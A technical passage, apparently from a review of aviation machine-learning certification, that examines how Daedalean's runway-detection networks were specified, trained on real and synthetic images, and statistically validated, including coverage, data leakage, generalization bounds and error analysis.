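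Cappi, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?*, addressed landing, using a design modelled on Daedalean's. They began with the positions and orientations an aircraft could have on approach, within 3 nautical miles of the aiming point on the runway, on a descent path of 2.2° to 3.8° and up to 4° to either side. They then used the camera's geometry to calculate where the runway could appear in the image. They also asked experts which visible features mattered, and turned the results into requirements for the dataset. Cappi and colleagues want developers to justify how they translate a condition such as mist into ranges of brightness and contrast, because something visible could be left out of the specification at this step.

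The work also exposed cases that the network could not handle. A detector cannot determine which of two parallel runways the pilot intends to use, so Cappi and colleagues limited the operating space to approaches where only one runway was a possible target. They also required the whole runway to be visible, with nothing in front of it. This removed some positions they had originally included, because the closest ones were past the threshold, where a forward-looking camera cannot see the near end of the runway. Such restrictions must be reported to the engineers responsible for the whole system, who must either accept them or change the design. Daedalean changed the design to handle parallel runways, so that the runway is chosen by the pilot or taken from the flight plan.

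A precise definition at least lets developers check their images against it. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) used the approach geometry from Cappi and colleagues to check LARD, a public dataset of synthetic and real landing images. Of the 12,212 training images, 7,868 (64%) were inside the limits, and the researchers removed the rest before training their network. Keeping them would also have been reasonable, since training on a wider range of conditions than the system will meet can make a network more stable.

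The written definition in that study also required clear daylight and no fog or other bad weather, but the 64% figure was based only on the approach geometry. Position is easy to check in a synthetic image because the software needs the camera's position to generate the image.

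## Collecting, labelling and checking the runway images

Once developers have defined the operating space, they need images that cover it. Daedalean used more than 200,000 real images and more than 30,000 synthetic ones to develop the runway extractor, the network that works out the runway's geometry. The real images came from 14 airports in Europe and the United States, and people labelled every one by hand. Balduzzi and colleagues estimate that a trained operator takes about 20 seconds to label an image, which adds up to more than 1,100 hours for the real images.

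### Recording and storing the images

Daedalean recorded the images from rented aircraft and partners' aircraft. The onboard computer saved every image uncompressed, in the format the landing system uses in flight. The team used the same camera as the finished system so that it would not have to show that a network trained on images from one camera works with another. Other parts of the recording equipment could differ.

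To prepare for the demonstration in Florida, the team made three two-hour flights there and recorded more than 40 approaches. An approach takes about 90 seconds, or 540 images at six a second, so these flights supplied about 20,000 images, a tenth of the real ones. They added less variety than one would expect from so many images, because 25 of the approaches were to a single runway at Sebastian Municipal Airport.

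After each flight, staff upload the recordings to an archive that lets people add and read files but not change or delete them. For each item, the archive software computes a hash, a short code that changes if the contents change, and stores it with the hashes of the items used to make that item. A trained network is therefore linked to its dataset, the dataset to the labels, and the labels to the flight recordings. An assessor can trace the inference model on the aircraft back to every image behind it and check that none has changed. For automated steps, the archive also keeps the version and settings of the tool, so that developers can repeat the step exactly. The hashes use MD5, which reliably reveals accidental damage but offers less protection against deliberate tampering, because researchers showed in 2004 how to make two different files with the same MD5 hash.

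### Labelling and inspection

Annotators mark the runway in each image with an adapted version of CVAT, an open-source labelling tool. Software then uses these marks to compute both the rectangle for the runway detector and the six numbers for the runway extractor. This saves labour, but a misplaced mark gives both networks a wrong label.

Consistent labelling mistakes do more harm than random ones. If every annotator placed the threshold slightly too far down the runway, the network would learn to do the same, and it would still score well because its score measures agreement with the annotators' labels. Balduzzi and colleagues recommend checking labels against independent data, such as the aircraft's satellite navigation track.

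The inspection procedure follows ISO 2859, a standard for inspecting batches of goods by sampling. The developers send the annotators a list of landing sequences with precise instructions, and the annotators return the labels as a single batch. A program checks the format, then a developer inspects a small random sample and accepts or rejects the whole batch. The inspector may not correct a label or ask the annotators to fix only the errors in the sample, because the sample is used to judge the labels that nobody inspected, and correcting it would leave those unchanged.

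The protection this gives depends on the sample size, which Balduzzi and colleagues do not state. A random sample of 50 labels would contain no errors about 60% of the time if 1% of the batch were wrong, and about 8% of the time if 5% were wrong. At least one bad label got through. Among the images with the largest errors, the team found one where the network had outlined the runway correctly and the annotator had not.

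### Data quality under DO-200B

CoDANN I applied the quality criteria in DO-200B, the standard for aeronautical data, to images. According to Balduzzi and colleagues, five of the criteria keep their original meaning: resolution, traceability, assurance level, timeliness and format. The archive provides traceability, for example, and the automatic check of each batch covers format.

Accuracy and completeness needed a new interpretation for images. In a navigation database, accuracy means how close a stored coordinate is to the true one, while for images it means that labelling errors are small and unbiased. A reviewer can check a navigation database for completeness by comparing it with a list of the runways it should contain. That check isn't possible for images, so CoDANN I defines completeness statistically, as having enough images, each drawn independently from the operating space. EASA's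 2021 guidance splits this definition in two, calling data complete if they cover the operating space and representative if they also match how often its conditions occur.

DO-200B does not explain how to show that a set of images is complete or representative, and *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* lists it among the standards that are insufficient for AI-based systems. The question was still open after the CoDANN studies ended, and EASA made data completeness and representativeness the first task of a research project on approving machine learning, which ran from 2022 to 2024 with €1.475 million of EU funding.

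### Measuring coverage

Balduzzi and colleagues use a simple measure of completeness called the coverage ratio. The developer divides the range of each continuous parameter, such as distance, into *n* equal intervals. A parameter with separate categories, such as season, keeps its categories. Every combination of intervals and categories forms a box. With *m* continuous parameters and *p* parameters that have *d*₁, …, *dₚ* categories, the number of boxes is

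*nᵐ* × *d*₁ × … × *dₚ*.

The coverage ratio is the share of boxes that contain at least one image.

The team calculated the ratio for the aircraft's position, using the training and validation images together. Dividing each parameter into ten intervals gave 1,000 boxes, and about 700 of them contained images, a ratio of 70%. Balduzzi and colleagues explain that the empty boxes represent situations that are dangerous to fly. But those situations are still within the operating limits, so a developer would have to find images of them or narrow the limits.

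A ratio of 70% is also limited evidence of good coverage, because a single image is enough to fill a box and one approach can fill a whole row of boxes as the aircraft gets closer. The 1,000 boxes cover only three parameters, and the number grows quickly as developers add more. Dividing all six components of the aircraft's pose into ten intervals each would give a million boxes, and 200,000 images could fill at most a fifth of them.

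The team also plotted the images against pairs of parameters, which showed where they were sparse or missing.

| Parameters | Gap | Assessment by Balduzzi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Approach angle and sideways deviation | Steep approaches far to one side | Dangerous to fly, so use altered or synthetic images |
| Distance and direction of the aircraft's nose | Close to the runway but pointing well away from it | Dangerous to fly, so use altered or synthetic images |
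| Height and direction of the sun | Sun more than 70° above the horizon | Rare, and little different to a camera from a sun at 70° |
| Weather and season | Poor weather | Collect more images |
| Runway width and length | Wider than 50 metres | Collect more images |
| Runway width and length | Very long and narrow | Very few such runways exist |
| Surroundings | Desert | Collect more images |

Balduzzi and colleagues conclude that the data were not complete enough, which they expected for a project of this size. They welcome the large share of approaches at 3.5° to 4.5°, because the data should be densest where the system will operate most. But 3° is the usual angle for instrument approaches at larger airports, and they did not estimate how often each condition would occur in service. Recorded position broadcasts from aircraft could provide part of that estimate.

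Plots of this kind can still miss an empty combination. None of them compares the sun's height with the length of the runway, for instance. In an invented set of 1,000 images, the two might combine like this:

| | Short runway | Long runway |
|---|---|---|
| Low sun | 0 | 200 |
| High sun | 300 | 500 |

The set has 200 images with a low sun and 300 of short runways, so checking each parameter separately would show full coverage. The coverage ratio for the two together is 75%, because the team visited the short runways around midday. If the two conditions are unrelated in service and occur as often as in this set, 6% of approaches (20% of 30%) will be to a short runway with a low sun, a combination the network has never been given images of. Plotting every pair of parameters would reveal this gap but could miss a gap among three parameters, such as a short runway with a low sun in winter.

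### Altered and synthetic images

Developers can fill some gaps in the image set with synthesized data instead of more flights. CoDANN I defines synthesized data to include computer-generated images and real photographs that developers have altered in ways the aircraft's own system would not.

Daedalean's team cropped, rotated and mirrored the training photographs, changed their brightness, contrast and colour saturation, and warped them to imitate slightly different viewpoints. Software can calculate the new label for each altered image, so nobody has to mark the runway again. These alterations expanded the training set to about 100 million samples, roughly 500 versions of each original, but added no new airfields or weather.

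Wholly synthetic images came from Imaginator, a Daedalean program that builds three-dimensional scenes from flight surveys or from terrain data and aerial photographs. A developer chooses the scene, the camera's position, the sun and the weather, and Imaginator produces an image with an exact label. Further processing can add lens defects and sensor noise. The program makes it easy to produce images of conditions that are rare or too dangerous to fly in.

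But an image that looks real to a person may still differ from a photograph in ways that affect a network. Even simple alterations can take an image outside the operating space. Mirroring, for example, reverses the number painted on a runway. Because of the random rotations, the network trained on images at many angles of roll, although aircraft usually approach with their wings level. Balduzzi and colleagues attribute to this mismatch a slight but consistent error that the network made on real images in the vertical position of the vanishing point.

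They therefore require developers to analyse the difference between synthetic and real data before relying on the synthetic data. They also keep altered images out of the validation and test sets, and put wholly synthetic images in a separate validation set. The results support this separation, because mixing synthetic and real images would have made the network look more accurate than it was. Partway through training, the error in the vertical position of the vanishing point was within 4.8 pixels for 95% of the synthetic validation images, but within 16.8 pixels for 95% of randomly chosen real images.

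To justify training on synthetic images, a developer could train one network with them and another without, then compare the two on real photographs. Balduzzi and colleagues do not report such a comparison. It would be hardest for dangerous approaches, where synthetic images are most useful, because there are few real photographs to test on. The developer would have to compare the networks in milder conditions and argue that the result also applies to the dangerous approaches.

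### Near-duplicates in different sets

The training set contained about 85% of the images, real and synthetic. The team also made six validation sets of about 2,000 images each, which together held roughly 5% of the total. Balduzzi and colleagues do not account for the remaining 10%.

How developers choose the held-out images matters as much as how many they hold out. Consecutive images from an approach are a sixth of a second apart and almost identical. If a developer held out 15% of them at random, about 98% of the held-out images would have an immediate neighbour in the training set. A network that had only memorized its training images would then also do well on the held-out ones. This problem, called leakage, would make results on a test set misleading in the same way.

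Holding out whole approaches removes these neighbours, but the network may still have trained on images of the same runway from other days. Only holding out whole runways shows how the network performs at a runway it has not seen. Daedalean's validation sets included all three kinds of split. The table gives the errors in the vertical position of the vanishing point, measured partway through training.

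| Validation set | New to the network | Median error (pixels) | 95% of errors within (pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random real images | Only the exact image | 1.6 | 16.8 |
| Valkaria, Florida | The approach | 1.3 | 6.4 |
| Buochs, Switzerland | The approach | 1.0 | 15.9 |
| Brno, Czech Republic | The approach | 6.2 | 52.8 |
| Excluded runways | The runway | 16.8 | 292.4 |

The network did no worse on new approaches to Valkaria and Buochs than on randomly chosen images. On new runways, its median error was about ten times as large as on the random images. Balduzzi and colleagues conclude that the network had memorized some aspects of the runways in its training set. The factor of ten is rough, because 2,000 images amount to about four approaches and the new runways may have been unusually difficult. Still, splitting the data only by image would not have revealed the problem.

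The similarity between neighbouring images also reduces the effective size of the dataset. Across the training approaches, Balduzzi and colleagues found that the network's errors remained related for about three seconds, or 18 images. By that measure, an approach of 540 images is equivalent to about 30 independent ones, and the 200,000 real images are equivalent to about 11,000. Even 11,000 may be too high, since many of the approaches were to the same runways. Completeness as CoDANN I defines it requires independent images, so the number a developer should count is closer to 11,000 than to 200,000.

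### Independent verification of the data

Reviewers can catch such problems near the end of the W, in the step called independent data and learning verification. They can use the archive to list the flights and runways used to train a network and compare them with those in the test set. Comparing only the hashes would miss leakage between nearly identical photographs, because their hashes are completely different.

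Under Daedalean's procedure, the team also marks some recordings as test data immediately after collection and leaves them unlabelled until the final verification, so developers cannot measure a network's error on them beforehand. The FAA project never used this safeguard because it had no finished test set. Balduzzi and colleagues describe the review only briefly and do not report any problems it found.

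Reviewers who work from the same documents as the developers are unlikely to notice a condition missing from the requirements, and they can miss labelling errors for the same reason. If the labelling instructions define the runway threshold wrongly, a label that follows them will pass inspection, and only an outside measurement, such as a surveyed position, would reveal the error.

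## What can be guaranteed about images the network has not seen

The argument behind the W-shaped process requires a bound on the network's error for images it has not seen. Statistical learning theory, the mathematics of learning from samples, provides such bounds under certain conditions.

### The form of the guarantee

The in-sample error *E*_in is the average of the metric *m* over a set of labelled images. Its counterpart for new images is the out-of-sample error,

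*E*_out = the mean of *m*(*f̂*(*x*), *f*(*x*)) over images *x* drawn from 𝒳.

Here *f̂* is the network, *f* gives the right answers, and 𝒳 is the operating space together with the probability of each image in it. Nobody can calculate *E*_out directly, since it covers every image the camera might ever take. The difference *E*_out − *E*_in is the generalization gap, and Balduzzi and colleagues give the typical form of a guarantee about it:

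*P*(*E*_out − *E*_in < *ε*) > 1 − *δ*.

The developer wants the gap to be smaller than the tolerance *ε*, and *δ* limits the probability that it is not. The probability *P* describes chance variation in which images are collected, not the chance of a bad landing. If a hundred teams each collected their own images and calculated a bound with *δ* = 5%, on average at least 95 of the bounds would be correct. The other teams would have collected unusually easy images without knowing it.

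For a given *δ*, the tolerance *ε* shrinks as the number of images grows. How quickly it shrinks depends on whether the network was trained on those images.

### Bounds based on the model's complexity

A network adapts to its training images, so a bound based on them has to allow for how far it could have adapted. The simplest way is to count the networks that training could have produced. For a single network chosen in advance, Hoeffding's inequality, a result from 1963, limits the chance of a misleading average. If the metric lies between 0 and 1 and the *n* images are independent,

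*P*(|*E*_out − *E*_in| ≥ *ε*) ≤ 2 exp(−2*nε*²).

If training could have produced any of *M* networks, the chance that at least one of them has a misleading average is at most *M* times as large. Setting that chance equal to *δ* and solving for *ε* gives

*ε* = √((ln *M* + ln(2/*δ*)) / (2*n*)).

Each network in the runway extractor has about 2.25 million parameters. If each parameter takes 32 bits, *M* is 2 to the power of 72 million, and ln *M* is about 50 million. With 200,000 training images, *ε* is about 11. The bound is true but useless, because two errors between 0 and 1 can't differ by more than 1. Reducing *ε* to 0.01 would take about 250 billion images.

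Theorists have found better measures of complexity than a count of networks. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension is the largest number of images that a family of networks could sort into two classes in every possible way. For large networks it usually exceeds the number of training images, so a bound based on it is still useless. PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") depend on how far training moved the network from a starting point that the developer fixed before seeing the data. Many trained networks still work after heavy compression, so they are simpler than their parameter counts suggest, and PAC-Bayes bounds can be made tighter by taking this into account.

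PAC-Bayes bounds have given meaningful but weak guarantees for large networks. Balduzzi and colleagues cite a bound from 2019 that guaranteed an accuracy of just over 5% on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, when the measured accuracy was 65%. Kaindl and Kramer (2020), in *Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning*, describe the newer bounds as still wrong by orders of magnitude, but add that they rank networks in roughly the same order as measured errors do, so a developer could use them to choose between designs. Little has changed since. According to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026), objective LM-04 in EASA's guidance asks for quantifiable generalization bounds, but the guidance acknowledges that those from learning theory are typically too loose for large networks.

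Complexity bounds also require the training images to be drawn at random from the operating space. Many of Daedalean's images were altered or synthetic, so they did not meet this requirement. Kaindl and Kramer warn of a similar problem when developers respond to a poor result by adding difficult cases to the training data.

Balduzzi and colleagues still recommend calculating complexity bounds as a check for overfitting and needlessly complex designs. They compare this to static analysis, which examines source code without running it, and compare measurement on held-out images to software testing. They only had time to calculate a bound based on held-out images.

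### Bounds based on held-out images

If developers fix the network before anyone measures it on the test images, *M* is 1 and the number of parameters no longer matters. Hoeffding's inequality then gives the number of images needed:

*n* ≥ ln(2/*δ*) / (2*ε*²).

A developer could set the metric to 1 when the network's error on an image exceeds some tolerance and to 0 otherwise, so that the average is a failure rate. Measuring this rate to within one percentage point with 95% confidence takes about 18,400 images, and measuring it to within a tenth of a point takes a hundred times as many. Only the test images have to match the operating conditions, so altered and synthetic images in the training set don't invalidate this bound.

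For rare failures, the formula requires far more images than necessary, such as 18 billion when *ε* is 1 in 100,000. A better method is to test until enough images have passed without a failure. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent images is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when *n* is about 3/*p*, so showing a rate below 1 in 100,000 with 95% confidence takes about 300,000 images. One failure raises the number needed to about 474,000.

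The table gives the figures for several rates. The last column assumes that an approach supplies the equivalent of 30 independent images, as estimated earlier from the similarity of neighbouring images.

| Failure rate per image to be shown | Independent images needed, with no failures | Approaches needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 100 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 1 million |
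| 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | 100 million |

Aviation regulators set failure limits per flight hour, and the strictest is one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. At six images a second, the network processes 21,600 images in an hour of approaches. If it failed on 1 image in 100,000, it would fail about once every 4.6 hours of approach, or once in 185 landings. If every such failure were catastrophic, the failure rate per image would have to be below about 5 in 100 trillion, which is too low to demonstrate with any test set.

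A single bad image does not necessarily mislead anyone, because the landing system combines each estimate with earlier ones. The rest of the system must therefore provide the reliability that the aircraft needs beyond what image tests can show. It has less to provide when the system assists a pilot, since a pilot who can see the runway may notice the error.

Kaindl and Kramer propose using the bound on a learned component's error when calculating hazard rates for the whole system. They argue that learned components might even have a better safety case than ordinary software, because there is no practical way to calculate a failure probability for new software. The comparison is fair, but a probability for a network is useful only if the assumptions behind it are true.

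### The calculation for the runway extractor

Balduzzi and colleagues did not count failures. For each of the six numbers that describe the runway, they calculated a normalized error,

*e* = (estimate − labelled value) / *s*,

where *s* is the standard deviation that the extractor predicted for that estimate. A value of 2 means that the error was twice the predicted standard deviation. If the predicted uncertainties were exactly right, normalized errors would have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

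Hoeffding's inequality does not apply to these errors, because they have no upper limit. Balduzzi and colleagues assumed instead that they follow a normal distribution with an unknown mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*. The average of *n* independent errors then lies within

*ε* = √2 *σ* erf⁻¹(1 − *δ*) / √*n*

of *μ* with probability 1 − *δ*. The inverse error function, erf⁻¹, converts the probability into a number of standard deviations. They took *σ* to be less than 5 and *n* to be 1 million. They made *δ* small enough for the limits on all six means and all six standard deviations to hold together with a probability of at least 1 − 10⁻⁷. With these values, *ε* is about 0.029. A related calculation gives the range for *σ*.

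| Number describing the runway | Measured mean | Measured standard deviation | Guaranteed range of *μ* | Guaranteed range of *σ* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanishing point, horizontal | 0.284 | 0.570 | 0.255 to 0.313 | 0.370 to 0.739 |
| Vanishing point, vertical | 0.088 | 0.710 | 0.059 to 0.117 | 0.554 to 0.845 |
| Inclination angle | 0.073 | 0.582 | 0.044 to 0.102 | 0.375 to 0.740 |
| Angle between the sidelines | 0.024 | 0.646 | −0.005 to 0.053 | 0.464 to 0.789 |
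| Bisector angle | −0.001 | 0.506 | −0.030 to 0.028 | 0.230 to 0.678 |
| Distance to the threshold | −0.110 | 0.731 | −0.139 to −0.082 | 0.581 to 0.863 |

All the standard deviations are below 1, so the extractor's uncertainty estimates were too high on these images. That is safer than estimates that are too low, but it puzzled Balduzzi and colleagues, who expected four networks of the same design to agree too closely. They suggest that the models may be somewhat unstable.

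An engineer could use the ranges to estimate how often large errors occur. With the worst values for the horizontal position of the vanishing point (a mean of 0.313 and a standard deviation of 0.739), the error would exceed three predicted standard deviations in about 1 image in 7,000.

These guarantees are hypothetical because the million test images did not exist. Balduzzi and colleagues took the means and standard deviations from the validation images and assumed "optimistically" that a million test images would have given the same values. The six validation sets held about 12,000 images in total. With *n* = 12,000, *ε* would be 0.26, and the guaranteed range for the first mean would be about 0.02 to 0.55.

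Collecting and labeling a million images would be feasible. Balduzzi and colleagues estimate that it would take 46 hours of flight with a runway in view and about six weeks of labeling by a team of 20 annotators.

The assumption that *σ* is below 5 does little harm. The measured values are around 0.5 to 0.7, so it only makes the ranges for the means wider than necessary. The assumption of a normal distribution matters more. In plots, the errors followed a normal curve for most images but departed from it at the extremes, which contain the large errors that could endanger an aircraft. The figure of 1 in 7,000 depends entirely on these extremes. Counting the test images whose errors exceed a fixed tolerance would avoid the assumption but would need about 3/*p* images.

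Balduzzi and colleagues also left one runway out of the calculation because the errors there were clearly biased. They attribute the bias to a lack of training data and say that including the runway would have shifted the glide slope in their later simulations. But they describe the validation images as measuring performance on arbitrary runways, and the images cannot measure that if they exclude a runway where the network performed badly.

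The confidence of 1 − 10⁻⁷ accounts only for the chance that the sampled images are unrepresentative. It doesn't account for the chance that one of the assumptions is wrong, which is much larger than one in ten million.

### Consecutive images

Every formula above requires independent images, but consecutive images from a video are not independent. Errors in the landing system stayed correlated for about three seconds, or 18 images, so a million consecutive images would count as about 55,000 independent ones. This would increase *ε* from 0.029 to 0.12 in the calculation for the extractor.

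A faster camera illustrates the effect. Balduzzi and colleagues point out that at 30 images a second, a team could collect a million images in 9 hours instead of 46, though with less diversity. The formula gives the same *ε* for both sets. If one image every three seconds is counted as independent, the 9-hour set has only about 11,000 independent images, and *ε* should be 0.27.

Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge the correlation but did not account for it in the guarantees. They propose that a complete analysis should investigate its source, include it in the calculations, or use filters designed for correlated errors. A developer can correct the guarantees simply by dividing *n* by 18. To compensate for the smaller *n*, the team would need about 830 hours of approaches instead of 46. They would not need to label more images, since annotators could label one image in 18 and lose little information.

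Dividing by 18 is still too optimistic if the errors have a cause that lasts longer than three seconds. A runway's slope or unusual markings affect every approach to it. For a claim about runways in general, the independent unit is therefore closer to a runway than to an image. If a network passed its tests at 14 new airports chosen at random, the same number Daedalean used for all its data, this would show with 95% confidence only that it would pass at about 80% of airports or more. Showing with the same confidence that it would fail at fewer than 1% of airports would require it to pass at about 300.

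A developer could avoid that problem by approving runways individually. The landing system already needs each runway's width from its database, so it could offer guidance only at runways where the network has passed a test. The guarantee would then cover new approaches to known runways, for which the validation results were mostly much better. By the table above, about 100 approaches to each runway without a failure would show a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 images there, provided the approaches covered the weather, light and seasons in which the system would operate.

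### Conditions that differ from the tests

A bound from held-out images applies only if the images in flight come from the same distribution as the test images. Cima and colleagues call this match "an essential prerequisite". Even a small mismatch can make the bound far too low. If 1 landing in 1,000 takes place in conditions missing from the tests, the network could fail on every image of those landings. The overall failure rate would then be about 1 in 1,000, a hundred times the rate that 300,000 faultless test images had seemed to rule out. More test images from the original conditions would not reveal these failures.

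An experiment with a different runway network shows how much the error can grow when conditions differ from those in the training images. Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026) studied a hypothetical system that keeps an aircraft on the centreline after touchdown, in *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*. They used small networks that other researchers had trained on images of one runway in a flight simulator, and compared the combined squared error in sideways position and heading. A network trained only on afternoon images had an error of 3.3 on new afternoon images and 3.9 on morning images, but 68.9 on night images. A bound calculated from the 6,595 afternoon test images would have been correct for afternoons but too low by a factor of about 20 at night.

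Balduzzi and colleagues describe two safeguards against this. Developers must define the operating space and show that the data match it, and a monitor on the aircraft must reject images from outside that space. The monitor has a good chance of catching a night image if the network was trained only on daylight images.

The monitor cannot detect a change in how often familiar conditions occur. If a customer flew mostly at 3°, instead of the 3.5° to 4.5° most common in Daedalean's images, the monitor might flag none of the images, but the average error could still differ from the one in the tests. Recording how often each condition occurs in service would reveal the change. If the developer had also measured the error separately for each condition, it could easily recalculate the average for the new mix.

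### Averages over easy and difficult conditions

Separate measurements also help with the problem that an average can hide poor performance in some conditions. Paul and colleagues tested a network trained on all four light conditions in the simulator, with these results:

| Test images | Error |
|---|---|
| Overcast | 2.7 |
| Morning | 3.2 |
| Afternoon | 3.7 |
| Night | 15.7 |

The average is 6.4 over all the test images, about a quarter of which were night images. If only 5% of landings took place at night, the average would be about 3.9, little more than the 3.2 for the other conditions alone.

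The errors that Balduzzi and colleagues report for separate validation sets are worse than the pooled guarantees suggest. Partway through training, only 23% of the errors in the vertical position of the vanishing point on excluded runways were within one predicted standard deviation, compared with the 68% expected for a normal distribution with correctly predicted uncertainty. If those errors were normally distributed around zero, their standard deviation would be about 3.4 times the predicted one, but the guaranteed upper limit for that ratio is 0.845. Later training may have narrowed the difference, but the guarantees pool new approaches to familiar runways with approaches to new runways, and they omit the biased runway.

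A developer could instead calculate a separate bound on the failure rate for each condition that matters. To show a failure rate below 1 in 100,000 in each of ten conditions, with 95% confidence in all ten bounds together, the developer would need about 530,000 independent images per condition, or 5.3 million in total. Combinations of conditions would multiply the total, so the developer would have to choose which ones to bound. Paul and colleagues argue that analysing a learned model in isolation is not enough for uses like this, and that the safety argument must connect the model's accuracy and data to hazards for the aircraft. The developer could use that connection to make the choice, since the same error matters more when the pilot has less time to correct it.

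### Choosing among models

The bound for a fixed network stops being valid if the developer uses the test images to choose the network. If the developer picks from *M* finished candidates, replacing 2/*δ* with 2*M*/*δ* in the formula restores it:

*n* ≥ ln(2*M*/*δ*) / (2*ε*²).

The exception that Cima and colleagues allow for testing several models requires relatively few extra images, because the number needed grows with the logarithm of the number of models. At 95% confidence, choosing from 20 candidates takes 1.8 times as many images as testing one, and choosing from 1,000 takes 2.9 times as many.

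The formula does not cover a developer who looks at the test results, improves the network and tests again, because later candidates then depend on the test images. To cover this case, *M* has to count every network the developer might have built in response to any possible result. If each test reveals only a pass or a fail, ten tests could lead to about 1,000 different networks, which is still few enough for a useful guarantee. If the developer sees the failed images, there is no useful limit on the number of possible responses.

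The FAA project's calculation does not account for the team having already used the validation images to choose between models, and Balduzzi and colleagues do not state how many models the team compared. Leaving out the biased runway was also a selection based on results. A larger *M* would not correct for it, because *M* counts networks and the team had changed the data.

### Other kinds of guarantee

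Conformal prediction uses held-out images to attach a margin to each prediction instead of bounding an average error. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025) applies it to the rectangles that several detection networks draw around runways. In a simple version, the developer runs a finished network on *n* calibration images and records how far each rectangle would have to grow to contain the whole runway. The developer sorts these distances from smallest to largest, takes the one at position (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*), rounded up, and adds it as a margin to every future rectangle. The enlarged rectangle will contain the runway with probability at least 1 − *α*. With 999 calibration images and *α* = 5%, the margin is the 950th smallest distance.

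The method needs no assumption about the shape of the error distribution. For the landing system, it could provide a measured margin to replace the arbitrary one the software uses now, which expands each rectangle to three times its size before passing the image to the extractor. But the method still assumes that new images resemble the calibration images, and its probability is again an average over easy and difficult conditions. Very small values of *α* also require many calibration images. For an *α* of 1 in 100,000, the developer would need at least 99,999, and with that minimum the margin would be the largest distance measured in any of them.

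*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* describes a way to avoid statistics for networks that reproduce a lookup table whose inputs are a few measured quantities divided into steps. A computer can run such a network on every combination of steps, compare each answer with the table and store all the deviations. No unseen inputs remain on that grid, so the generalization gap there is zero. This cannot work for the runway extractor because there are too many possible images, more than 10^39,000 even for greyscale images of 128 by 128 pixels with 256 levels.

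An applicant with a camera system therefore has to rely on sampling and agree with the authority on how small *ε* and *δ* should be. *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components* (Agogino, Brat and colleagues, 2024), NASA's advice to the FAA and industry, lists generalizability and representative data among the evidence that a learned component needs. It does not specify how much evidence would be enough for a component of a given criticality. Balduzzi and colleagues do not derive their *δ* from the consequences of a failure either.

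## Testing the trained network on images and in flight

Daedalean's team used the validation images to investigate which images cause large errors and why, since a bound on average error does not show this. The team then flew the landing system in Florida.

### Measuring the network's errors

During training, an algorithm adjusts the network to lower a single number called the loss. The runway extractor outputs six numbers that describe the runway, each with a predicted standard deviation. For one of the six, the loss on an image is, apart from a constant,

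ln *s* + *d*² / (2*s*²),

where *d* is the difference between the estimate and the label, and *s* is the predicted standard deviation. Suppose the estimate is wrong by 4 pixels. The loss is 8.0 if the network predicted an *s* of 1, 1.9 if it predicted 4, and 2.8 if it predicted 16. The lowest loss comes from an *s* that matches the typical error, so training teaches the network to estimate its own uncertainty even though nobody labels the images with it. The full formula treats the six numbers together and includes the relations between their errors.

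The loss is hard to relate to a landing, so the team also tracked the median error and the error that 95% of images stay within, separately for each output and each validation set. They also measured the share of errors smaller than the predicted standard deviation. This share should be about 68% if the errors follow a normal distribution, and a lower share means the network is overconfident.

### Four training experiments

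The four training experiments that Balduzzi and colleagues describe were on the other network, the runway detector. The first network overfitted. The second was simpler and trained on more heavily altered images, but its loss was higher on both the training and the validation images. The alterations might have been too heavy for the amount of data, the network might have become too simple, or the algorithm might have settled on a poor solution that small adjustments could not improve. The third experiment addressed the last possibility by varying the learning rate, because larger adjustments can move the network away from such a solution. The validation loss still levelled off above the target and then rose. The fourth experiment reached the target with further image alterations and a lower learning rate, which repeatedly dropped and jumped back up, giving the loss curves a sawtooth shape.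 The team tried variants of the fourth setup, found none better, and stopped.

The second and fourth experiments each changed two things at once, so they do not show which change helped. The loss also does not show how many runways the final detector misses.

### Errors on familiar and new runways

The published error measurements are for the runway extractor. The angle between the runway's sidelines matters most, because the computed height depends on it. The table gives the errors in that angle after 275 rounds of training, which usually ran for up to 1,000 rounds.

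| Validation set | Median error | 95% of errors within | Errors within one predicted standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic images | 0.1° | 1.0° | 87% |
| Random real images | 0.4° | 1.8° | 78% |
| Valkaria, new approaches | 0.4° | 1.1° | 75% |
| Buochs, new approaches | 0.5° | 2.0° | 77% |
| Brno, new approaches | 0.9° | 1.9° | 42% |
| Excluded runways | 1.7° | 6.6° | 22% |

For a 23-metre runway seen from a height of 200 metres, underestimating the angle by 1.7° would put the aircraft about 69 metres too high, and an error of 6.6° would be as large as the angle itself. The network was also badly overconfident on the excluded runways. This makes the errors more harmful because the filter that combines successive estimates gives more weight to those with a small predicted uncertainty.

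Balduzzi and colleagues conclude that the network generalizes well to new approaches at familiar runways but needs further development for new runways. They attribute slightly larger systematic errors at Buochs to the approach pattern there. The figures for Valkaria and Buochs support their conclusion, but those for Brno do not. Fewer than half of the network's errors at Brno were within the predicted standard deviation, even though it had trained on other approaches there. They do not mention Brno when they discuss systematic errors.

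### The worst errors

The team next pulled out the training and validation images with the largest errors and found three causes.

- **Distance.** A faraway runway is small and blurred, and its sidelines are nearly parallel in the image. A slight error in their directions then moves the point where they meet by a long way.
- **Faulty labels.** The network's own outline was correct in the example shown, so it had not learned the annotator's mistake.
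- **Closeness.** In the last second before the threshold, the view changes greatly from one image to the next, and the training set contained few such images. The system's operating range ends well before this point, but the team could correct the imbalance by selecting these images more often in training.

Balduzzi and colleagues conclude that they understand the worst errors and see no unexpected bias. This is reasonable for the images they examined, but their ranking could have missed important errors. They ranked images by the average absolute error across all six outputs, which mixes lengths with angles. Errors in the vanishing point's position can be very large, so they could easily dominate the average. An image with a modest vanishing-point error but a dangerous error in the sideline angle might not rank near the top. Ranking images by the resulting error in height or glide slope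 would avoid this.

A search for extreme cases can also miss a moderate error that affects every image of a runway. The team left one validation runway out of the statistical guarantees because its errors were too biased.

### Blurring parts of the image

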